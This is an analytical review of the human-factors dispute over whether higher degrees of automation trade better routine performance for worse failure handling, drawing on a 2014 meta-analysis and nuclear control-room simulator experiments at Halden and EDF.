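# Degree-of-automation trade-offs in realistic process-control simulations: the null findings and the dispute over them

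## The predicted trade-off and the evidence it came from

Operators in a nuclear power plant's control room follow written procedures for much of their work. A computerized procedure system puts those procedures on a screen. The simplest version only displays the steps. More automated versions also read the plant data that a step refers to and show whether the plant meets the condition, and the most automated ones carry out the steps themselves. Operators with the most automated version should normally finish a procedure faster and with less effort than operators who look up every value and work every control by hand. But they should do worse if the software fails, because they will have followed the plant less closely while the software was working.

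This prediction comes from human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with technical systems. Researchers call it the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The evidence for it comes mainly from laboratory experiments with students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control-room simulators, looked for the effect with professional crews and reported that it did not appear. Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and other researchers behind the prediction replied that the experiment did not properly test it, and the dispute continues.

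### Degree of automation

"More automation" can mean that a machine takes over work at a later stage of a task, or that it has more authority at the same stage. The usual scheme has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk on two NASA-related experiments, illustrated both dimensions with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. While the pilot is still assessing the situation, an aid with little authority displays all the nearby aircraft, and one with a lot of authority displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At the decision stage, an aid with little authority offers a choice between climbing and turning left, while one with a lot of authority instructs the pilot to climb and may also fly the manoeuvre.

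Degree of automation is how much of a task's mental and physical work the machine takes over. It combines the two dimensions, rising with later stages and with greater authority. The older term, levels of automation, refers to ranked scales from fully manual to fully automatic, though many authors use the two terms interchangeably. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

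One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it has more authority at the same stage, the same authority at a later stage, or more authority at a later stage. The definition doesn't rank a system with great authority over the analysis against one with slight authority over the decision. It also doesn't measure the distance between ranks, so going from displaying a procedure to checking plant data may be a larger or smaller step than going from checking to executing.

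### Four predictions

The lumberjack model consists of four predictions about what happens as the degree of automation rises.

1. Routine performance improves. This is how well operator and system do together while the automation works as intended.
2. Workload, the mental effort that the task demands, falls. That is true almost by definition, since a machine that does more leaves the person less to do, provided that supervising the machine does not become a burden of its own.
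3. Situation awareness declines. The term means an operator's grasp of the current state of the process, what it means and where it is heading.
4. Failure performance gets worse. Operators are poorer at detecting and handling a situation in which the automation has failed.

The proposed explanation is that operators give their spare attention to other tasks and check a reliable system less and less often, which researchers call complacency. They also understand less of what is going on, because people remember actions they chose better than actions they watched. Operators in this condition are "out of the loop", and when the automation fails they are slow to notice or to work out what has happened. Their manual skills may also have faded. Wickens expects operators to respond worst to the first failure, which comes as a complete surprise.

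The predictions are separate claims, and an experiment can test one without testing the others. An experiment in which nothing fails provides no evidence about failure performance. If the experimenters record only what happens during a failure, they cannot show that automation helped beforehand, so they cannot show a trade-off. Testing the causal explanation also requires measuring what operators knew before the failure. Much of the later dispute is about which of these the simulator experiments measured.

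A designer can use the model to calculate whether extra automation is worth having. If it brings a gain B each time it works and an extra loss C each time it fails, and it fails with probability p, then it is worth having on average only if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × C. At one failure in a thousand uses, the extra loss would have to be 999 times the gain to cancel it out, which could be the case in a nuclear plant or an airliner. If performance during failures holds steady up to some fairly high degree of automation and only then drops, a designer can automate up to that point without any extra loss.

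### The 2014 meta-analysis

Some experiments had shown the full trade-off, others had shown no effect, and a few had suggested that a medium level of automation worked best. Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore combined the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, published in 2014. They found 18 studies from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

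Six years later, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues described a stricter rule, under which a study had to measure performance on the automated task and also either failure performance or situation awareness. The looser rule fits the 18 studies better. For instance, a table in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* shows that one of the 18, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's 2001 experiment with airline pilots, has a result only for routine performance. So the evidence for any one prediction comes from fewer than 18 studies, and for failure performance it comes from only nine.

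The analysis ranked the conditions within each study according to which differences were statistically significant, then measured how the ranking related to degree of automation using Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (the outcome always falls as automation rises) to +1 (it always rises). "Failure" meant that the automation broke down completely and the operator had to do the task by hand.

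| Outcome | Prediction for more automation | Studies with data | Average tau | Results of the single studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | 16 | +.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Workload, as operators rated it | Lower | 12 | −.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | Lower | 11 | −.29 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Failure performance | Worse | 9 | −.34 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |

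All four averages are in the direction the model predicts, but the evidence for them varies in strength. The improvement in routine performance is clear (p < .001). The decline in failure performance is statistically significant (p = .03), but barely more than half of the studies show it. The results for workload and situation awareness are both at about p = .05 in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Wickens himself later called the loss of awareness weak, though significant. He added that a correlation between lost awareness and poor failure performance does not show that one causes the other.

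The paper put most emphasis on the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. Six of the studies compared systems on either side of it. Across those six, the average tau for routine performance was +.68. The average for failure performance was −.90, a large apparent cost, but only two of the six studies measured how people performed after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. This is reason to suspect that the boundary matters, but weak support for a design rule. The paper nevertheless used the result to recommend keeping operators involved in deciding and acting where taking over by hand is a serious concern. It also questioned the popular view that medium automation is best, and argued that each step up brings some benefit and some added risk.

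### Microworlds and complex work settings

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students, and that one of those four used military personnel working on a task outside their expertise. Onnasch and her co-authors had looked at whether experience changed the effect and found no sign that it did, but four studies are too few to establish much either way. In their 2020 article, Wickens and colleagues agreed that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis. They explained that few such data existed in 2013, but said that aviation accident and incident reports often pointed to the same problems.

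The tasks were also mostly laboratory tasks, such as microworlds, which are simplified computer tasks that keep some features of real work and that a newcomer can learn in minutes or hours. One of the 18 studies, by Li, Wickens, Sarter and Angelina Sebok at the University of Michigan, is typical, and Wickens described it in his talk. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. The real task takes long training because the operator has to control six directions of movement while piecing together the views from three cameras, so the researchers simplified it. Participants steered by hand, steered with the help of an orange line that marked the correct path, or used an autopilot that followed the line for them.

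Participants practiced for several hours with perfect automation, then completed seven trials. In the first six, everything worked, and more automation meant faster and more accurate movement. In the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the orange line led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. The researchers counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. Performance suffered most with the autopilot and very little with the line alone. This is a textbook example of the lumberjack effect, and the experiment could show it so clearly because the researchers controlled what participants knew about the automation and exactly when it failed.

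A full-scope simulator, by contrast, reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant and the work of its control room, so a fault in one system affects others, and the crew has to diagnose it while alarms, procedures and other tasks continue. The participants are normally licensed operators, who are formally qualified to run a nuclear plant's control room. They know the process better than an experimenter could teach it in an afternoon, and they have established habits of checking and dividing up the work. Experiments with the robotic arm cannot show whether such operators lose track of an automated process the way a student does after six good trials.

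Jamieson and Skraaning judge whether a study's results apply to complex work by whether it used professional operators working within their own field, a high-fidelity simulator, and realistic scenarios. These criteria reflect a view they share with the sociologist Charles Perrow, that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind and not just in degree. If that is right, more laboratory studies would not establish that the results apply to complex work. They accept that the 2014 results can help engineers design automation for simple work environments.

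Most of the four studies without student participants met the three conditions only in part. One tested air traffic controllers on a medium-fidelity simulator, and another gave active-duty military personnel futuristic scenarios on a laboratory simulator. Going by Jamieson and Skraaning's descriptions, only the experiment with airline pilots met all three, and it contributed a result only for routine performance. By this definition, the meta-analysis included no evidence about failure performance in a complex work setting.

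### The exchange from 2018 to 2024

The public argument began in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published David Kaber's article on the weaknesses and uses of levels-of-automation models, with commentaries in the same issue. Kaber had run several of the experiments in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning's commentary included early results from an experiment of their own with licensed operators. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk they gave that April (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), listed automation studies going back to 1997, most of them from the Halden Reactor Project's simulator laboratory in Norway.

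*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reported the full experiment and appeared online in *Human Factors* on 26 July 2019. Wickens and colleagues submitted their critique that December. Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), followed on 7 February 2020, and the journal printed all three pieces consecutively in its June issue.

Skraaning and Jamieson then asked what researchers should count as a failure of automation. Their article *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) was the main article in a December 2024 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, alongside fifteen commentaries. Some commentaries addressed the same question. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, for example, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a complementary classification of automation errors.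 Mica Endsley, whose definition of situation awareness most of the field uses, returned to the 2019 experiment and criticized it at length. Skraaning and Jamieson replied to her and the other commentators in a rejoinder.

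## Whether degree of automation can be identified in real plant work

Testing the lumberjack model in a control room requires knowing which of two situations is more automated. This is easy in a microworld, because the experimenter builds both versions. It is harder in a nuclear plant, where many automatic devices run at once and which of them are active depends on what the plant and the crew are doing. Jamieson and Skraaning examined this problem by reanalysing two exploratory experiments from HAMMLAB, the Halden Reactor Project's control-room simulator laboratory. They asked whether the degree of automation in real work is an abstraction with no basis in reality.

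### The 1998 experiment on the NORS simulator

The 1998 experiment rested on the assumption that automation and task are hard to separate in real plants. Starting up a plant, for instance, relies on programs that switch equipment on in sequence, while a sudden fault sets off safety systems that are otherwise idle. On this view, changing only the automation while keeping the task the same produces artificial results.

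So they varied the scenarios instead. They looked for realistic scenarios that already differed in complexity and in how much the automation did, then adjusted them to fit a two-by-two grid of high or low automation and high or low complexity. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios and decided together which counted as high automation and which as low.

This design mixes the effect of automation with the effects of everything else that differs between the scenarios. If crews did worse in the high-automation scenarios, they might have lost track of what the automation was doing, or the faults in those scenarios might have been harder to diagnose. Testing more crews would make the average for each scenario more precise, but it would not separate these explanations, because there would still be only six scenarios and the automation would still vary together with the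 faults, the alarms and the time pressure. The designers deliberately accepted this because they cared more about realism than about isolating a cause. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data and got ambiguous results.

They then asked whether the three experts could have classified the scenarios wrongly, and tried to check the classification against technical records of what the automation had done. The simulated plant had five kinds of automatic device:

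- Interlocks block certain actions in safety-critical situations.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as power level, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within predefined operating values.
- Protections keep it within predefined safety-critical values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

For each kind of device, Jamieson and Skraaning had the number involved in a scenario and the total time they were active. They had the same two figures for "manual replacements", work that operators did by hand in place of a device. From these they calculated many indexes. One added up the activities of controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the manual replacements. Another did the same with durations. Others combined frequency with duration, left out the manual work, or used a single kind of device.

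An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. Scenario A has many short activations of automatic devices and two long manual jobs. Scenario C has three long-running devices and four short manual jobs. Scenario B is in between.

| Invented scenario | Automatic activations | Manual replacements | Index by count | Automatic minutes | Manual minutes | Index by duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
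| A | 12 | 2 | +10 | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| B | 8 | 3 | +5 | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 40 | 10 | +30 |

Scenario A is the most automated and C the least by count, but the order reverses by duration. Both indexes subtract what people did from what machines did, and neither is obviously better.

Jamieson and Skraaning had the same trouble with the real scenarios. Their calculations disagreed widely, and they could not match them to the experts' assessment. They concluded that almost any classification of the six scenarios was possible. The last two findings seem to conflict, since the experts' classification is itself one of the possible ones. Presumably they mean that no calculation they had independent reason to trust agreed with the experts.

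Their pessimistic reading was that automation and task are inseparable in real life and that classifying complex work by degree of automation is problematic. The index results support this less strongly than they appear to. Each scenario has twelve numbers, two for each of five kinds of device and two for manual work. With only six scenarios, an analyst free to choose the weights could almost always produce any set of scores. The same is true of any composite index with more components than cases, even if what it measures certainly exists. Requiring sensible weights, so that automatic activity always raises the score and manual work always lowers it, narrows the choice but still leaves many options. A more informative test would have fixed the formula in advance or asked a second team of experts to classify the scenarios independently. Three people who decide together produce only one classification,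 so their agreement is little evidence that other experts would classify the scenarios the same way.

The indexes also measured how active the automation was, which isn't what degree of automation means in the lumberjack model. For example, an interlock that operators cannot override has a great deal of authority even if it acts once, for a second, while a controller that keeps a tank level steady is active for the whole scenario but determines almost nothing important. The indexes' failure is therefore evidence against measuring degree of automation by activity, and only indirectly against the concept itself.

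Even with better records, a more basic difficulty would remain, because the model's definition ranks systems by stage and authority but has no rule for combining several functions. Without such a rule, one scenario is clearly more automated than another only if at least one function is more automated and none is less so. Suppose two scenarios differ in five functions, and each function is independently equally likely to be more automated in either scenario. The chance that one scenario is more automated in all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. In the other fifteen cases, somebody has to decide how much each function counts.

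A researcher who automates one function further and leaves everything else alone doesn't have this problem, because the other functions are automated to the same degree in both designs. So asking which of two designs for the same function has the higher degree of automation usually makes much more sense than asking for the degree of automation of half an hour of plant operation. Holding everything else constant is sometimes artificial, as the designers of the 1998 experiment would object, but an engineer deciding whether a procedure system should only display a step or also carry it out has to compare two such designs for the same plant and task.

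### The 2009 experiment on the HAMBO simulator

The 2009 experiment avoided the ranking problem by using an extreme degree of automation. The researchers used computer scripts to make HAMBO, a boiling water reactor simulator, run as a highly automated plant. The automation carried out the process-control tasks that take the plant from cold start-up to 50% reactor power, and did basic monitoring for deviations while the plant was in a normal state. This is clearly more automation than when a crew starts up the plant by hand, so ranking the two doesn't require a formula.

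Jamieson's slides in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of talks from a Norwegian human factors forum, explain how operators worked with this automation. In the "Auto" setting, the software worked towards the goal of 50% power. If it ran into a problem, it paused and kept the plant in its current state until the operator resolved the problem and pressed "Continue". In one example, it paused because of trouble with the seal steam. None of the operators was used to automation that controlled a whole plant, and the researchers expected some of them to fall out of the loop.

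The search for such lapses was one part of a larger study, whose main experimental comparisons concerned staffing and displays. Maren Eitrheim and her colleagues at Halden summarize the study in an earlier collection from the same forum, Johnsen's *Fremtidige driftsformer og kontrollsystemer* (2010). Nine three-operator crews each worked through eight scenarios. In four, the crew ran one highly automated plant in the usual roles of reactor operator, turbine operator and shift supervisor. In the other four, the same three people looked after two plants, and one of them normally handled the main plant alone.

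Each scenario lasted up to 35 minutes and had an easy period followed by a difficult one. Berg (2013) explained in *Nye driftsformer i kjernekraft* that the automation was always reliable in the easy period and the faults were simple and independent of one another. In the difficult period the automation could be unreliable, some faults hid the root causes of others, and the crew was short of time.

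Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for out-of-the-loop events in stages, going from possible events to probable ones and then to true ones. They had several kinds of evidence:

- low scores for situation awareness and for task performance
- button presses by a process expert, who marked when a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and when it came back
- video recordings and simulator logs
- interviews with the crews afterwards

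The researchers first looked for outliers, results unusually far from the rest. Experts then reviewed the possible events and kept those in which operators were probably out of the loop. This left 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, compared with 127 cases in which the crew was in the loop.

The chart with these numbers does not give the unit, but a case is probably one crew in one period of one scenario, because nine crews, eight scenarios and two periods per scenario make 144 combinations, the sum of 127 and 17. The experts flagged 17 cases, or about 12%. If a case is defined this way, half of them come from easy periods, when the automation never failed and an operator who had stopped following it would have had less chance to get into trouble.

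The experts then analysed the 17 probable events. In their summary, Jamieson and Skraaning state that the performance losses they had expected under high automation were absent. The experts evidently did not accept the 17 as genuine examples, even though the crews were new to the automation and half of the periods were difficult by design. This is mildly surprising if highly automated plants reliably leave operators unable to step in.

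It does not test the trade-off, however, because in Eitrheim's account the main plant was highly automated under both staffing arrangements, and no crews started up the same plant by hand. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether 17 probable events, or none, is more or fewer than a less automated plant would have produced.

Searching for outliers also made a general decline hard to see. If the automation had made every crew somewhat slower to understand a fault, no crew would have stood out for that reason. Later stages could only remove events from the list, so anything the search missed was unlikely to be recovered. The method is sensible for finding a few convincing examples to study in detail, but it is a poor way to show that an effect is absent.

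The experts also had to distinguish operators who were out of the loop from operators who were overloaded. Crews performed worse when they looked after two plants (F(1,8) = 15.2, p = .005), and three of the operators who ran the main plant alone felt it was more than they could manage. A low score with two plants could easily come from too much work. The automation's behavior matters too, because software that stops, holds the plant steady and waits for "Continue" alerts the operator to a problem. This removes part of the difficulty the model describes, which is noticing that the automation is no longer doing its job.

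One result in Jamieson's 2011 slides may show a drawback of automation. Overall task performance with plant automation (PA) was no different from that in a "no PA condition", but operators were worse at detection, which at Halden means registering alarms and other deviations. This would be some evidence for the lumberjack model if the comparison was with operators who had no such automation. More likely, the comparison was between displays, because the experiment compared displays that showed the automation's activity with displays that did not, and Eitrheim's summary mentions no condition without automation of the main plant. If so, the result concerns how to present automation to operators, not how much automation there should be.

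### The disagreement with Kaber

In 2018, David Kaber agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the experimental results were inconsistent and that researchers should move towards the problems of real operating environments, but he still wanted to improve the frameworks. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) said that researchers need descriptions of how people actually respond to various levels of automation, and can use them to build more detailed frameworks for design. His example was a more precise version of the levels that SAE, an engineering society, had defined for automated driving.

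In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning say he also argues that the frameworks are handy, and that they are the best thing human factors researchers have to offer designers, who should not give them up until there is a replacement.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, especially for designing safety-critical systems. They also doubted that anyone would ever collect the data needed for finer models. Price warned in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines needed large amounts of human performance data that did not exist and probably never would. The number of possible combinations supports this doubt, since a framework with four stages and only three amounts of authority at each allows 3⁴, or 81, while the 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 studies.

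Their main objection was that more detail would not help if the concept was wrong. They borrowed this argument from Jordan, who wrote in 1963 that when a discipline gets stuck despite hard work, the cause is probably faulty concepts rather than a lack of facts. They suspected the concept because they saw no systematic flaw in the methods behind the existing evidence.

This argument by elimination leaves out a plausible alternative. The concept could be sound and the effect real, but its size could depend on the task, the operators' experience and the kind of failure. Small studies of such an effect would give inconsistent results too. In the same exchange, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

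Jamieson and Skraaning had considered elaborations of this kind, such as a separate ranking for each stage of automation or each system, or levels that change with the circumstances. They feared that researchers who adopted them would describe each division of work as a unique case and have no general predictions to offer designers. That concern is fair, but how serious it is depends on how many distinctions are needed. Kaber wrote that the theoretical levels have little importance for design if researchers cannot connect them to what they observe, a condition both sides could accept.

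Jamieson and Skraaning offered two examples from outside the nuclear industry to address whether levels are at least useful in practice. The first comes from a 2013 report by Abbott, McKenney and Railsback for a working group on flight-deck automation. Several airlines had policies for pilots that defined levels of automation as a simple ranking. With experience, they concluded that no such ranking existed, because pilots select the autopilot, the flight director, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently and in many combinations. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. One combination can be more automated than another in one function and less automated in a different function, which is the same difficulty found in the 1998 scenarios.

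The other example is from oil drilling. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield services company Schlumberger reviewed two well-known scales of levels of automation, which a technical section of the society had been discussing for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the audience found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman said the section considered the concept an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

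Kaber could point to the SAE levels as a successful use of ranked levels. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that SAE had kept its scale tidy by leaving out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in driving. The airline report is the most informative case, because the airlines had used ranked levels in daily operations before dropping them. The drilling example is an anecdote about one meeting, told by a participant in the dispute. All three cases concern whether ranked levels help people write policies, design equipment or set standards. They don't show how well operators perform when automation fails, which a scale could still predict even if it were too crude for a drilling engineer.

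### What this means for testing the model

If nobody can tell which of two real working situations has the higher degree of automation, designers can't use the lumberjack model to predict which is riskier. Researchers also can't show that the model is wrong about such work, because to find that performance stays the same as automation rises, they have to know that automation has risen.

Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept of degree of automation is faulty, yet in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* they ranked versions of a computerized procedure system by degree of automation and set out to test the model's predictions in a full-scope simulator. The two positions can be reconciled if the experiment is read as an argument on their opponents' terms, one that accepts the opponents' ranking, derives their predictions and checks whether they hold.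 If the predictions fail, either the model is wrong about this work or its central concept does not apply there, and in both cases designers should not rely on it. This argument is valid, but it doesn't establish which of the two is true. Nor does it by itself support the stronger claim in the paper's title, that the trade-off is absent from complex work settings.

The stronger claim requires that researchers can identify the degree of automation, and in the procedure experiments they arguably could. The versions differed in how much of the same procedural work the software did, so researchers had much less need to weigh one function against another than in the 1998 scenarios. If so, the results can count against the model. But Jamieson and Skraaning then cannot also rely on the assumption behind the 1998 experiment, that separating automation from task makes results artificial, because their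 own controlled experiments depend on that separation.

Ranking the procedure systems by degree of automation is also not enough to support a claim about complex work in general. A nuclear plant's controllers, protections and interlocks keep running whichever version of the procedures is on the screen, so moving from the least to the most automated version changes part of the crew's work but leaves much of the plant's automation as it was. If the experiments found no drawback to more automation, one possible reason is that the total amount operators had to keep track of did not change much.

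The measurement problem also limits what the other side, Wickens and colleagues, can conclude from aviation accident reports. A report can describe a crew that lost track of its automation, but it seldom includes a comparable flight with a lower degree of automation, so it leaves open whether less automation would have helped.

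## The two procedure-automation experiments

The case against the lumberjack model rests mainly on two controlled experiments from the early 2000s, in which people worked through plant procedures with software that automated different amounts of the work. One experiment used FITNESS, a full-scope simulator at the French electricity company EDF, and the other used the HAMBO simulator in HAMMLAB. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data years after their colleagues had led the original studies, partly to verify the results and partly to look for patterns across studies.

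### One procedure step at each setting

Most nuclear plants still use paper procedures. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, describe each operator marking up a printed copy and reading steps aloud while the supervisor and the rest of the crew follow in their own copies. Following a procedure also takes judgement. In a Halden study they cite, Massaiu and Holmgren (2017) examined actions crews took in complex emergencies that went beyond the current step, and found that 67% had good consequences. Crews need to understand the state of the plant to improvise well, and the lumberjack model predicts that automation reduces this situation awareness.

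A standard from the IEEE, an engineering society, sorts computerized procedure systems into three types. *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms* (Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Joe, 2015) lists what each type can do. Jamieson and Skraaning used the same standard, together with the four stages of information processing, to describe the settings in both experiments. The edition they used dates from 2011, about nine years after the experiments, so nobody designed the settings to fit its types. The types are still a good guide to what changes between manual and mostly automatic procedures.

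A relief valve lets steam escape when the pressure gets too high. In an invented step from a test of such a valve, the operator has to open valve V3, wait until the pressure in the outlet pipe rises, close V3 and confirm that it is closed. If it isn't, the operator goes to the procedure for a stuck valve.

| Setting | What the software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, on paper | Nothing | Finds the step, finds V3's controls and indicators, opens the valve, watches the pressure, closes the valve, checks its position, decides whether to change procedure |
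| Type 1 | Displays the step, with a link to the stuck-valve procedure | Everything else, as on paper |
| Type 2 | Also displays the outlet pressure and V3's position inside the step, works out whether "V3 closed" is true, and links to the valve's controls on a separate system | Opens and closes the valve, and decides whether to accept the software's result |
| Type 3 | Also has V3's controls inside the step and, on command, runs the whole sequence | Starts the sequence, supervises it, and takes over if it stops |

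Each type adds capabilities to those of the type above it in the table, so their ranking by degree of automation is clear, but the steps between them differ in size. Type 1 saves the operator some page-turning. Type 2 takes over much of the work of acquiring and analysing information. Type 3 also carries out actions, which puts it beyond the boundary that the 2014 meta-analysis emphasized.

If V3 opens and then sticks, an operator with a paper procedure has to notice that the indicator still reads "open" after the command to close. Type 2 software checks this itself and displays that the valve has not closed, and a Type 3 sequence should stop there because it cannot complete the step. More automation can therefore make a stuck valve easier to notice, as long as the software works. But an operator who only watched the test could still be slower to deal with the consequences, such as falling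 pressure.

If the software itself is instead wrong and displays "closed" while V3 is open, an operator who trusts it will miss the fault, whereas an operator with a paper procedure would read the indicator as usual. The HAMMLAB crews faced a stuck valve while the software was working correctly, and the two sides disagree about whether that counts as an automation failure.

### The FITNESS experiment

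EDF was already using automated procedures when this experiment took place in 2001 or 2002 (Jamieson and Skraaning's slides give both years). Its four N4 reactors, which started up in the late 1990s, have a partly automated system that selects the emergency procedure to suit the plant's status. According to Fernandes and colleagues' summary, Tasset and Labarthe (2000) considered the system a success overall. But they also observed that crews had trouble understanding the logic of the procedures and, when in doubt, seemed to accept the system's recommendations too readily.

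Participants worked individually on the FITNESS simulator and could ignore the procedure software. The researchers recorded how long participants took to detect a fault and to complete the scenario. They scored task performance with OPAS, Halden's Operator Performance Assessment System, in which process experts decide beforehand what a scenario demands and then rate operators against it. They also measured situation awareness and workload.

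Participants did routine work more efficiently, which here probably means faster, when procedures were more automated, F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. So the experiment supported one of the model's four predictions, that more automation improves routine performance.

An F value compares how much the average scores differ between settings with how much scores vary for other reasons. If the settings made no difference, it would usually be around 1. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom. The first is one less than the number of settings, so this analysis compared three. The second depends on how many people took part. If each person used all three settings, there were six participants, because (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10. If each person used only one, there were thirteen. Either way,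 the experiment was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect on failure performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants inconsistently. They call them mostly engineers rather than licensed operators in a list of possible explanations for the null findings, but licensed operators in a table that compares studies. The first description is more believable because they raise the participants' background in the list as a specific problem with the study, while the table has the same description for both procedure experiments and may repeat it by mistake. The version of the table in their published reply to Kaber omits the FITNESS experiment. If most participants were engineers, the experiment doesn't meet Jamieson and Skraaning's own conditions for complex work.

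The use of engineers doesn't explain very well why the predicted decline in failure performance didn't appear, though. Engineers without an operator's habits of checking should be more inclined to rely on the software, and because they worked alone, nobody else could catch a fault they missed. Both conditions should have made the decline easier to see, unless the engineers differed so much in skill that the variation in their scores hid it.

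Because participants worked alone, another possible drawback of computerized procedures could not appear. Roth and O'Hara (2002), in a study that Le Blanc and colleagues review, saw a significant breakdown in communication when crews used these procedures.

A better explanation is that using the automation was optional. Participants in the most automated setting could still work by hand, and the more of them did so, the less the settings differed. If the software slows a person's response to a fault by 20 seconds but only half of the participants use it, the average delay is 10 seconds, which a small experiment will probably miss.

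But routine work did become faster, so at least some participants must have used the software enough to benefit. They may have used it while everything went well and switched to manual work as soon as something looked wrong. That would explain why routine work improved without any loss during failures. It would also mean that people can avoid the trade-off when they are free to choose how much automation to use. That would be useful to know, but it would be little help to a designer working on a plant where operators have to use the system.

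Jamieson and Skraaning also quote a Halden report which concluded that, to detect the effect of procedure automation, "more sensitive and valid measures are required". On that view, the null findings arose because the measures missed the effect. On another slide, they ask whether "the 'a' threshold" explains the results, presumably meaning the degree of automation up to which failures cause no extra loss. If all three settings were below that threshold, participants could have gained from automation without losing more when it failed, and the results would be compatible with the lumberjack model.

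### The HAMMLAB experiment

The HAMMLAB experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning published in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, avoided several of these problems. Eight licensed crews of three operators carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system in scenarios where a valve failed to close. The experiment compared a manual setting with three settings that offered increasing support from COPMA, a computerized procedure system developed at Halden.

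Halden collected the data in 2002, and the article appeared online 17 years later. Wickens and colleagues point out that the experiment was not originally designed to test the lumberjack model. Jamieson and Skraaning write in the abstract that they selected their measures from the model, which must mean that they chose from what the original team had recorded. That would explain why the study has no measure of routine performance.

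Each crew worked in all four settings, in an order that varied between crews. This repeated-measures design let the researchers compare each crew with itself, so a strong crew wouldn't make one setting look better than another. But a crew that had found a stuck valve in one scenario would look for it if the scenario were repeated. The researchers therefore had to use different scenarios, some of which were harder than others.

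Suppose, for example, that automation adds 10 seconds to a crew's response, and that working by hand takes 40 seconds in scenario A and 100 seconds in scenario B. One crew does A by hand and B with automation, and takes 40 and 110 seconds, so automation appears to slow it by 70 seconds. Another crew does B by hand and A with automation, and takes 100 and 50 seconds, so automation appears to save it 50 seconds. The average delay is the correct 10 seconds, but the two crews differ so much that a statistical test would probably not detect the delay unless the analysis allowed for the difference between scenarios.

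Jamieson and Skraaning mention this criticism in their slides and answer that other HAMMLAB experiments used very similar methods and did find the effects the researchers expected. This is a reasonable defence of the laboratory's methods in general, but those effects may have been larger than the ones at issue here.

The study had six measures, all relevant to the dispute:

- the crew's response time
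- task performance, scored with OPAS
- situation awareness, measured with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), which asks operators after a scenario which process parameters mattered
- workload
- the operators' ratings of how well they and the automation cooperated
- the operators' ratings of "out-of-the-loop performance"

The last item, despite its name, is the operators' own judgement of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop, not a record of performance. The results below come from the 2018 slides, except the effect size for situation awareness (0.11), which was calculated from the F value given there.

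| Measure | Expected with more automation | Result with more automation | F value | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower | No effect | Not given | Not given |
| Task performance (OPAS) | Worse | No effect | Not given | Not given |
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Lower | Higher | F(3,63) = 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Workload | Lower | No effect | Not given | Not given |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | No separate prediction | Worse | F(3,63) = 14.69 | 0.41 |
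| Rated out-of-the-loop performance | Worse | Worse | F(3,63) = 5.12 | 0.20 |

The authors' main evidence against the lumberjack model is in the first three rows. Crews with more automation were not measurably slower to respond to the stuck valve or measurably worse at handling it, and they did better on the questionnaire. The ratings are the main evidence for the model. Operators reported more difficulty as the software took over more of the procedure, and the slides present the out-of-the-loop ratings as possible support for the model.

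Operators noticed a large difference in what the settings were like to work with, so the ratings also make it less likely that the null findings arose because the settings were too similar for the crews to tell apart. The difference apparently wasn't in effort, because the workload ratings stayed the same.

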